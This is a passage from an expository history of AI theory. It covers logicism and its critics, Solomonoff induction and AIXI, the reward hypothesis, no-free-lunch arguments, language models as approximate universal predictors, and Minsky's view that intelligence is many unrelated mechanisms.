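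McDermott reconstructed the logicists' argument to find its weak step. The logicists held that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, which people can and should write down before they write the programs that use it. They then needed a way to tell what that knowledge implies without running a program, and deduction was the only well-understood way. The approach therefore makes sense only if a good part of thinking is deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it got that way is choosing among several explanations that would fit.

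McDermott considered and rejected six defences of the logicist position. One was to add a metatheory, a second body of sentences specifying which inferences the program should try. He objected that nothing could be said about this choice in general, and that far too much would have to be said about any particular case. He also argued that a metatheory powerful enough to control reasoning freely would be a program written in an awkward language. He concluded that researchers should resign themselves to writing programs that manipulate knowledge as data.

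McCarthy answered point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written while McDermott's paper was circulating as a draft. He agreed that the soda cup example took more than deduction, but thought deduction was essential to it. Similarly, a planner can more or less prove that a plan works within a model of the situation, but needs other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits. He said his group had solved the shooting problem twice within months. He also noted that formal default reasoning was less than ten years old, and expected that anyone who set out to replace logic would end up "reintroducing most of logic".

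An unsigned 1986 draft in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, probably gives the best reply. It matters only whether a machine could usefully make an inference by deduction, not whether people make it that way. Someone who has never studied geometry sees that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and after Euclid the same inference is a deduction. Similarly, deciding whether a piece of code tests for prime numbers became a deduction when computer scientists gave programming languages an exact meaning.

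This is a good answer to McDermott's claim that so little of thought is deductive, but it gives much less support to the hope that logic will be enough. According to the draft, bringing each new aspect of the world within mathematics took many years of foundational work and often required major inventions. If every new kind of subject needs such work, the human effort per subject stays large, as scruffies predict.

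Other critics thought McDermott had not gone far enough. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) pointed out that deduction can show that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help in finding it or comparing it with alternatives. In their experience at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, people could not write down the knowledge a program needed before building it. Much of what an expert knows is in no textbook, and it emerged only when the expert watched a half-built program make an obvious mistake. Doyle, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related point in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). Two agents with identical beliefs can be "competent or comatose" depending on what they want, because most valid deductions are a waste of time and only an agent's goals determine which are useful. Still, he wanted to keep the logicists' habit of specifying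 a system before building it, and to extend it to preferences and plans.

Carl Hewitt of MIT thought the root problem was contradiction (*Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, 1986). An organisation judging whether a nuclear power station is safe will have many small models of it, made by different people at different times, and some will imply that it is safe and others that it is not. Deduction works well inside each model. But if a program combines the models, classical logic lets it derive anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Hewitt expected people and computers to settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation.

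On the whole the critics were right that logic was not sufficient, and McCarthy was right that this was no reason to drop it. The original frame problem came from a particular way of writing axioms and the shooting problem from particular default logics, and both had technical remedies. But those remedies came from people who already understood the subject, and none supplied what Bobrow, Stefik, Doyle and Hewitt had found missing. Something other than deduction still had to choose the facts, pick which of the endless valid inferences were worth making, and decide what to give up when two sources disagreed.

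### Checking what other systems write

Hewitt also identified the strength on which logic's present role depends. A reader can judge a formal proof from its text alone, at any time and without knowing how anyone found it, so finding proofs and checking them can be entirely separate jobs. Each line is either an axiom or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines, and a checker confirms that each rule gives the line it should. The work of checking depends on the length of the proof, not on the number of failed attempts that came before it.

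In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks them. A language model can now write the proof, as happened with many of the mathematical results of 2026. The model may find its proofs by something closer to educated guessing than to deduction. This does not harm the result, because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step, and the model can try again. Developers can also use the outcome of the kernel's check as a reward in training. Deduction is therefore used for checking, the job Bobrow and Stefik thought it suited, while the search is left to a method that makes mistakes.

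The same technique works for software. A person specifies what a program should do, a learned system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker verifies the proof. The guarantee covers only what the person specified. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

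## Universal prediction and reward maximisation as the single method

Logicists needed people to write down the facts, and deduction alone could not choose between several explanations that fitted them. In the theory of universal prediction, a learner starts with no facts about the world. It considers every explanation that can be written as a computer program, drops those that the data contradict, and gives more weight to shorter ones. This method comes closest to what the neats hoped for, because a few lines of mathematics define it completely and theorems describe how well it works. But no computer can run it, and researchers disagree about how much it reveals about systems that computers can run.

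### Short programs as explanations

The theory needs an exact measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

*K*(*x*) = min { length of *p* : program *p* prints *x* }

A program can print a million binary digits of the pattern 010101… with one instruction in a loop, so the complexity of that string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it, may be only a few hundred bits. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program prints them too. If the million digits come from tossing a coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. At most one string in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The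 choice of programming language changes these lengths by no more than a constant, since a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended McCarthy's 1956 workshop, published a method of prediction built on the same idea in 1964. Given the digits *x* seen so far, his predictor takes every program whose output begins with *x* and gives it a weight of 2 to the minus its length:

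*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The probability that the next digit is 0 is then *M*(*x*0) / *M*(*x*). The weights have a natural interpretation, since 2^(−length) is the chance of typing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit.

Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and, to keep the sum small, that only three programs fit them. The lengths here are invented.

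| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 0s forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 |

The shortest program has 32 times the weight of each of the others, so the predictor gives a 0 a probability of 33/34, or about 97%, without a built-in rule to look for repetition. If a 1 comes instead, only the third program still fits the data, and the predictor switches to it.

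The guarantee follows from the weights. Suppose that some program of *K* bits, possibly using random numbers, really does generate the data. The predictor includes that program with a weight of 2^(−*K*), so the probability it gives to any string is never less than 2^(−*K*) times the true one. Taking logarithms, its total log loss (the same loss that developers use to train language models, here in bits) exceeds that of the true source by at most *K* bits, however long the sequence. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the inequality that turns this into a bound on prediction error:

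total expected squared error ≤ *K* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *K*

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the errors add up to at most 693 over an endless sequence, so the average over the first million predictions is below 0.0007. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that the predictions therefore become good once the sequence is long enough compared with the program that generates it.

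### From prediction to action

A predictor only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions, and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. In notation close to that of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the formula has three lines:

- next action = arg maxₐ *Q*(*h*, *a*)
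- *Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σₑ *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + maxₐ′ *Q*(*hae*, *a*′)]
- *ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−*K*(ν)) × ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ)

The bottom line of the formula is Solomonoff's mixture again. Each ν is a possible environment, a program that answers actions with percepts, and the last factor is the probability that this environment would have produced these percepts in response to these actions. Summing over all environments, with the simple ones weighted most, gives *ξ*, the agent's overall expectation. In the middle line, *h* is the history so far, and *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of each next percept if the agent now does *a*. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the most the agent can expect to collect afterwards, once *a* and *e* are part of the history. *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it does *a* now and then acts as well as possible until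 some final step. In the top line, the agent picks the action with the highest *Q*.

A small example shows why the formula needs no separate rule for when to explore. An agent can press one of two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 5. The right one always gives 0 in a simple environment, which has a probability of 0.8, and always gives 10 in a more complex one, which has a probability of 0.2. With one press left, the right button gives 2 on average, so the agent presses the left one. With ten presses left, always pressing the left button gives a total of 50. Trying the right one first gives 100 in the complex environment and 45 in the simple one, where the agent switches to the left button after one press. The average is 56, so the agent tries the right button first.

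*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". To give AIXI a new task, people only have to supply the reward.

AIXI provably has the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more. Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed this average as a definition of intelligence. AIXI's top score is close to true by definition, because the score uses the same weights as the agent. AIXI may still do badly in a particular environment. The programming language used to measure simplicity hardly matters when predicting a long sequence, but it can matter a great deal to an agent that cannot start again. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI stick to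 a poor course of action indefinitely, because it expects every alternative to end its rewards.

Neither the predictor nor the agent is computable. Computing *M*(*x*) would require knowing which programs eventually print *x*. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may print *x* at the next step, or never, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of *M*(*x*) will rise towards the true value, but there is no general way to compute how far off the estimate still is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's more damaging finding that no computable approximation can have any of the predictor's optimality properties. Practical programs based on AIXI do exist, but the early results were a long way from general intelligence.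 One by Joel Veness and others learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man in about 2011.

### Reward as the single goal

Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind made a similar proposal without the mathematics in *Reward is enough* (2021). They suggested that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In their example, a squirrel that acts to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need perception, memory and even enough language to foresee a mess from what people are saying. On this view, researchers don't need a separate goal for each ability, because maximising one simple reward in a rich enough world requires all of them.

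Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is that the abilities would arise from almost any reward, without being rewarded specifically. This is stronger than the trivial claim that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. It also differs from an older idea of Richard Sutton's, one of those colleagues, that all goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which Sutton's idea holds, but a goal can be expressed that way even if no agent can achieve it.

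Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Go researchers had long worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills as an integrated whole. This is impressive support for the hypothesis within Go. But AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules, and it could play millions of games against itself at no risk. A squirrel has neither advantage, and it starts life with much that it inherited through evolution. Silver and colleagues accept this, noting that a newborn gazelle has to know how to run from a lion before it has any chance to learn.

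Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the claim was "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its defenders only showed that known solutions were consistent with it. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation neither explains what people and animals do nor helps researchers to think about it, and links it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to expressing reward as a single number, because natural agents balance conflicting objectives and a powerful agent that maximises a single total is more likely to do harm. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but somebody then has to fix the weights in advance.

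Another problem, for the dispute between neats and scruffies, is that the hypothesis specifies a single goal and leaves the method open. Silver and colleagues say that a good agent might use algorithms nobody has discovered yet, and their hypothesis would be just as true of a kitchen robot made of two hundred hand-written modules, provided it kept the kitchen clean. They also conjecture that an agent could learn the abilities it needs by trial and error. This is the neat part of the paper, but the squirrel example is not evidence for it.

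### Legg's theorem

The ideal predictor is out of reach, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program that computers can run comes close to it, at least by a demanding standard. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes.

The proof starts by constructing, for any computable predictor *p*, a binary sequence that *p* always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the digits before it. For example, if *p* predicts the most common digit so far, and 0 when there is a tie, it first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 0 and the next digit is 1. Continuing this way produces the simple alternating sequence 101010…. The same method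 defeats a predictor that gives probabilities, because each digit can be the one with the lower predicted probability.

The program that generates this hostile sequence consists of *p* plus a few lines to run it and flip the answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn its own hostile sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*, and *p* itself must have a complexity of at least about *n*:

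if *p* learns every sequence with *K* ≤ *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − constant

A predictor of roughly this size is also enough. Legg describes one with a single built-in number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have printed far enough, then copies one that agrees with the data. The count takes about *n* bits to write down and can't be worked out by watching the sequence.

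A predictor can be complex in Kolmogorov's sense without having many different parts. Legg's predictor of *n* bits is one short loop and one long number, with no separate mechanisms for different subjects. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a general learner has to be a large collection of special tricks, though scruffies may be tempted to read it that way.

Under the theorem, simple predictors can still learn some complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a billion random digits come first. More importantly, Legg shows that one small, fixed program can learn every sequence whose generator needs fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th digit. Only sequences that take extremely long to produce can therefore require a complex predictor, and nothing suggests that the weather or conversation takes that long to produce. The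 small program is useless in practice, since after only 100 digits it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess. Adding more hand-written mechanisms is only one possible way around this shortage of compute.

A 10-kilobyte program has about 80,000 bits, so the theorem does not rule out a program of that size that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to about 80,000 bits. Such a program would fill only a few pages, and the sequences it learned could be very intricate. The theorem does rule out a universal learner in three lines of code, but most neats would be very happy with ten kilobytes.

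Legg's 2006 paper also contains a stronger argument against putting theory first. He proved that, for any consistent set of axioms, once *n* is large enough, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which the earlier theorem rules out. He put the limit on *n* at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and language. The results also apply to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict it. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This was an unusual conclusion for a theorist in 2006, and it describes the next twenty years of machine learning fairly well.

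### No free lunch

A better-known result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general learners altogether. Under this theorem, every learning method does exactly as well as guessing on unseen cases, averaged equally over all possible worlds. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either safe or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds. A learner finds out about two of the mushrooms and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two are, two worlds remain, one in which the third is safe and one in which it is poisonous, so any guess is right in one of them. There are four possible pairs of observations, so every learner is right in four worlds out of eight, whether it expects more of the same, expects a change or ignores the evidence. The same counting works for any number of mushrooms.

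A method can therefore do better than chance only if it has an inductive bias that happens to suit the world. An inductive bias is an assumption, made before seeing any data, that determines how the method generalises. Experience can't supply the first such bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by applying the same counting to whole learning problems. If all series of problems are equally likely, having solved a thousand of them gives no information about the next.

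Researchers often cite the theorem to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) use it to argue against the whole notion of general intelligence. They argue that people seem general only because people can't perceive what they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

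That is true, but it doesn't count against the neats' hope, which concerns the tasks that people can do or learn. Nobody needs a method that works equally well in all eight mushroom worlds. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger practical argument, that a system which devotes all its resources to one task will usually beat one that divides them among many. If so, specialised systems will always be in demand, whether or not a single method could produce a general one.

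Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply to the theorem directly. The theorem weights all possible worlds equally, which means assuming that data are as incompressible as coin tosses. Real data compress very well. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, which would be nearly impossible if the labels were random. If data from different subjects tend towards simplicity, a learner with the same tendency can do well at all of them.

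They then looked for that leaning in neural networks. They took tables of data such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a network designed for photographs on the resulting pictures. The network predicted well even though the pictures had no visual structure. They also generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew longer, much as Solomonoff's weights do. GPT-3 could have learned this pattern from human-written text, so they also tested untrained language models with random weights. These also assigned higher probability to simple sequences, but the sequences in the main test were only ten digits long, and simplicity there meant little more than repetition.

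One of their calculations concerns how much work people must do for each task. Suppose an engineer tests 100 million learning methods on the same 20,000 examples and chooses the best. With better than 99% probability, the chosen method's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. A program could make that choice as well as a person could, though running it would take an enormous amount of computation. The need for different methods on different problems therefore doesn't prove that people have to choose them.

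Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the experiments, but they ask what the simplicity is relative to. People have so far found the world simple in the languages they use, but expecting this to continue means relying on experience again. Ebtekar and colleagues instead call a predictor simple if a short program can produce it using all the information already available, just as a short command can download the long text of *Hamlet*. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this version of Solomonoff's only if its code already contains information about the data to come, as it would if someone had written next year's football results into it. The theorem guarantees that, with unlimited compute, no method anyone could actually have written would have done much better, but it can't guarantee that the world will stay predictable.

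### Language models as approximate universal predictors

Until recently, universal prediction had little to do with practical AI. Pretraining now connects the two. Suppose a collection of text mixes recipes, court judgments and computer code. To get the lowest average loss, a model has to infer the kind of text from the opening words and weight its predictions accordingly. The best possible model is a mixture like Solomonoff's, except that each source is weighted by how often it appears in the collection instead of by the length of its program. Li and Teng credit this account to Jordi Grau-Moya and others, who in 2024 trained neural networks on the output of random programs to bring the networks closer to the universal predictor.

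In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues build on this by suggesting that pretraining a very large model on internet text can be viewed as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. AIXI also chooses actions, so approximating it would mean adding planning and search to the predictor. They conclude that these arguments "lend some support" to the conjecture that pretraining followed by fine-tuning can go quite far towards general machine intelligence.

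Legg and Hutter are co-authors and have good reason to want their theory to matter, but the claim is cautious. It assumes a network flexible enough to represent the right predictor and a training procedure good enough to find it. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledge that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of recent progress. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the current method will not reach human-level AI without additions such as memory over very long tasks, continued learning after training, and reliable decisions in a changing environment. They regard these as extensions of the method, though a scruffy could equally regard them as the first of many separate mechanisms that intelligence needs.

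Calling a trained predictor an "approximation" of the ideal mixture may also overstate how well it predicts. Li and Teng calculated the extra prediction error when a predictor's log loss over the whole sequence is *η* bits higher than the ideal mixture's. Averaged over all sources, weighted by how common they are, the extra error is of order *η*. For a single source with weight *w*, it can be as large as the order of *η*/*w*. If *η* is a hundredth of a bit and the source makes up a millionth of the mixture, *η*/*w* is 10,000, while the ideal predictor's error would be at most about 14. The worst case is a model that predicts perfectly except after some very unusual opening, where it starts to guess. Such openings are so rare that the failure barely raises the average loss. This may help to explain why models with excellent benchmark scores can fail badly on unusual tasks.

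Li and Teng point out that developers can protect a neglected family of tasks by adding examples of it to the training data, which raises its weight. This remedy works within a single method, but someone has to notice the neglected tasks and find or generate the examples. Scruffies expect this kind of separate work for each task never to end. How much of it remains depends on how many of the tasks people care about are rare in the data, which no theorem can establish.

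### Agents inside the world

AIXI also can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. It treats its own decisions as coming from outside the environment, and it can't correctly model a second agent like itself. This is a defect in a model of intelligence, because people spend much of their time predicting others who are predicting them.

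*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so they have to learn about themselves too. The difficulty is an endless regress, in which one agent predicts another that is predicting the first. The theory avoids this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, and that answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. With the oracle, each agent's hypotheses can include the world it lives in, including the other agents, and its predictions then converge on the truth.

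The extended theory changes how agents behave in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Under standard game theory, players should betray each other even when they are identical copies of a program. An agent in the extended theory treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so cooperates. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, but a theory of intelligence that left out other minds would miss much of what people use their intelligence for.

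These agents are still idealised. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from an agent that a computer could run, and treats it as a small part of a world that can carry out any computation. However large the agent grows, it has less capacity than the world around it. Unlike AIXI, it must constantly decide what to forget and which possibilities to ignore. Judged by its ability to keep finding new things it can learn to predict, the agent does worse as soon as it stops learning. In experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep finding such things, though simplified ones without the usual nonlinear functions did better as they grew.

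## The argument that intelligence is many unrelated problems

Solomonoff and Hutter looked for one principle behind all intelligent behaviour, but Marvin Minsky thought there wasn't one. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought people avoid mistakes such as putting a fork in an eye or leaving by the window instead of the door because they have a great variety of methods, all effective but imperfect. His book describes the mind as a society of small "agents", most of which would look like toys if they worked alone.

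In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) turned this picture into an argument. In his view, no single way of representing things, and no single measure of how similar they are, works for every goal, so a mind needs several kinds of representation and managers that can switch between them. Because a uniform network, with one kind of unit connected in much the same way throughout, can't supply these, he concluded that a mind must be built from different kinds of parts.

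### Similarity depends on the goal

Minsky's example is a pair of armchairs with the same shape. Someone who wants to sit down will find them equally good, but they may differ greatly in weight, fragility or cost. A common way to measure similarity is to describe each object by a list of numbers and add up the squared differences, giving each property a weight *w*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …

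Suppose both chairs score 8 for comfort, but one weighs 10 kilograms and the other 40. For the sitter, comfort has a weight of 1 and heaviness a weight of 0, so the distance between the chairs is 0. For someone who has to carry one upstairs, the weights are reversed and the distance is 900, so no fixed set of weights gives both answers.

A change of notation can also reveal a similarity that was invisible before. Minsky gives three logical formulas, in which AB means that A and B are both true:

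- A or B or C or D
- AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
- ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD

The formulas mean that at least one, at least two and at least three of the four statements are true. In a notation that counts true statements, they become S(1), S(2) and S(3). A program that compares the original formulas by counting shared terms would find nothing in common between them.

Minsky thought that people get around the problem by keeping several representations at once. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" forms a picture of the scene, a sense of the movements involved, a script for giving, and guesses about what Mary and Jack want. A listener who can't picture the scene can still use the script to work out that Jack now has the book. Minsky supposed that separate "agencies" in the brain maintain these representations, each in a format the others can't read, so managers work from summaries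 of what the agencies do. When two rules disagree, a manager might do best to ignore both and use other knowledge, such as a record of which method worked in similar cases.

The armchair example shows that no fixed measure of similarity is good enough. It does not rule out a single mechanism that takes the goal as another input and works out the weights itself. Whether a uniform network could do this was an empirical question, and in 1990 the evidence supported Minsky's view.

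### What uniform networks turned out to do

Minsky claimed that uniform networks can't handle nested structure without a short-term memory and can't do several things at once. He also claimed that they do only what they have learned to do and stop improving beyond some size. Today's language models are a fair test of these claims because they consist of a few kinds of layer repeated many times.

Minsky's complaint about nested structure was the best founded. In the sentence "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped", a reader has to hold three unfinished clauses and complete them in reverse order: the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the rat, and the rat escaped. If a network uses the same units for every clause, processing the inner clause overwrites the outer one. Minsky said that enough short-term memory would easily fix this, and developers later supplied it. A language model has a context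 window, the text it can use to predict the next token, and a mechanism called attention that finds the relevant parts of that text.

For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, which represents what it is looking for. Every token up to that point also has a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. The network multiplies the query and the key number by number, adds up the products and scales the sum to get a score *s*. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

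weight of token *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives an example that suits attention well: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Suppose, using invented scores and ignoring the other words, that at the word "it" the score for "dog" is 3 and the score for "window" is 1. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so "it" receives most of its information from "dog". If the second sentence is "She smashed it" instead, the query is different and "window" can get the higher score. A real model spreads this process over many layers, and each layer runs many such calculations side by side, each with its own learned way of producing queries and keys. In effect, each calculation is a different measure of similarity, adjusted to what the network is computing at that point. A single mechanism therefore does much of what Minsky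 wanted from several representations and a manager.

A model can also write intermediate steps into its context window and read them back, which lets it explore an alternative, abandon it and return to where it was. Minsky thought a network with too little memory couldn't do this. The context window is finite, though, and a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of steps for each token, so it will fail on deep enough nesting unless it writes the steps down. On the whole, Minsky was right that networks needed more structure. But people had to invent attention only once, and the same mechanism works on grammar, computer code and chess moves, so it added to the work of developing the method but hardly at all to the work of fitting the method to each task.

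Minsky's argument about doing several things at once came from the epilogue he and Seymour Papert wrote for a new edition of their book *Perceptrons*. If a task has two unrelated parts, each gets half the network. If each part splits in two again, the smaller parts get a quarter each, and after ten rounds of division each has less than a thousandth of the network. If the network is closely connected instead, the tasks interfere with each other. This argument depends on a network's knowledge and its work in progress occupying the same place. In a language model, the weights hold the knowledge and stay fixed during use, while the temporary numbers for each conversation are stored separately. One set of weights can therefore serve hundreds of conversations without mixing them up, and developers can set many copies to work on different parts of a problem. This refutes the claim that a uniform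 network can do only one thing at a time. Minsky and Papert's point about dividing resources still holds, since every extra copy needs its own memory and compute. Minsky added in the 1990 essay that ordinary computers have similar limitations and that the only remedy is more hardware.

The evidence is clearest against the claim that a trained network "can do only what it has learned to do". Minsky thought that people would generally have to change all of a network's weights to make it compute a different measure of similarity. Users of a language model can now do this by typing a sentence, asking it to compare two armchairs first for comfort and then for carrying upstairs, without changing any weights. The tasks also need not be ones that somebody has already solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in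 mathematics. Training could not have supplied those answers, because nobody had them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, he had seen more progress in his field in a day than in the previous thirty years, but he added that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given (Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*).

A narrower version of the claim still holds. A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the context is gone, unless the software around the model saves it as notes. Developers still have to update the model's weights to make a lasting change to the model itself.

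Minsky considered opacity the most serious problem. Nothing outside a network can read the knowledge in its weights, and he thought this would eventually stop the network from learning. To improve, a system has to identify which of its ideas led to a success and build new ideas from old ones, and he didn't see how it could do this without representing them explicitly. Back-propagation doesn't require explicit ideas, because it calculates how a change in each weight would affect the loss without anyone having to know what the weight represents.

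Networks have since grown much larger without reaching the limit Minsky expected. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at adding up long lists of numbers, and that a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. He admitted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. Minsky named no size at which learning would stop, and allowed that it might be "quite large enough for our purposes", so no finite network can refute him completely. He also exempted networks that could turn their knowledge into clear, separate concepts, and a model that writes out its reasoning in words arguably does some of this. But his prediction gave people a reason to expect little from large uniform networks, and that expectation was wrong.

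Neural networks remain opaque. In December 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

### Who has to arrange the parts

Even if a mind needs many different parts, people may not have to build them. Minsky expected much of the building to happen through learning. He imagined a designer at a terminal who would sketch which modules a mind should have, where each gets its inputs, how many examples it needs and which modules should reward which others, and then leave the details to learning. He compared this to sculpture, and thought it would be more like politics or management than the programming of his day. It would still take a great deal of human work. He estimated that a sketch of just the part that learns to recognise particular people might include dozens of different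 components.

Minsky also raised the objection that researchers could instead build "one single, huge net" and let it learn everything. He agreed that this was possible in principle, since evolution produced the human brain through one great search. But he objected that this search took a billion years and octillions of lives, and the result still had bugs such as superstition and an inability to concentrate. Minsky thus conceded that a single search procedure can produce a diverse mind. The remaining disagreement was about how much computation the search would take, and whether people could manage with less by designing the parts themselves.

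Evolution is a poor guide to how much computation that requires. An animal's life gives natural selection very little information, roughly how many descendants the animal left, whereas every token in training gives gradient descent a direction in which to move billions of weights. A language model also learns from text by people whose brains had already evolved, so training takes less computation partly because evolution and human culture did some of the work first. That saving may be smaller for skills that leave little trace in text, such as tying a shoelace by feel. But for anything that people write about at length, Minsky's argument from the computation required has lost most of its force.

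### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought intelligence was mostly a large collection of particulars, but they meant pieces of knowledge more than mechanisms. Their "knowledge principle" holds that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. They thought little of this knowledge could be generalised to other subjects without losing most of its power.

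Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build to work out the structure of molecules. They list how many structures the program had to consider for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N as its builders added each kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom forms | 14,715,814 |
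| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance readings | 1 |

The last set of rules eliminated more than a million candidates at once, but it would not help diagnose a disease.

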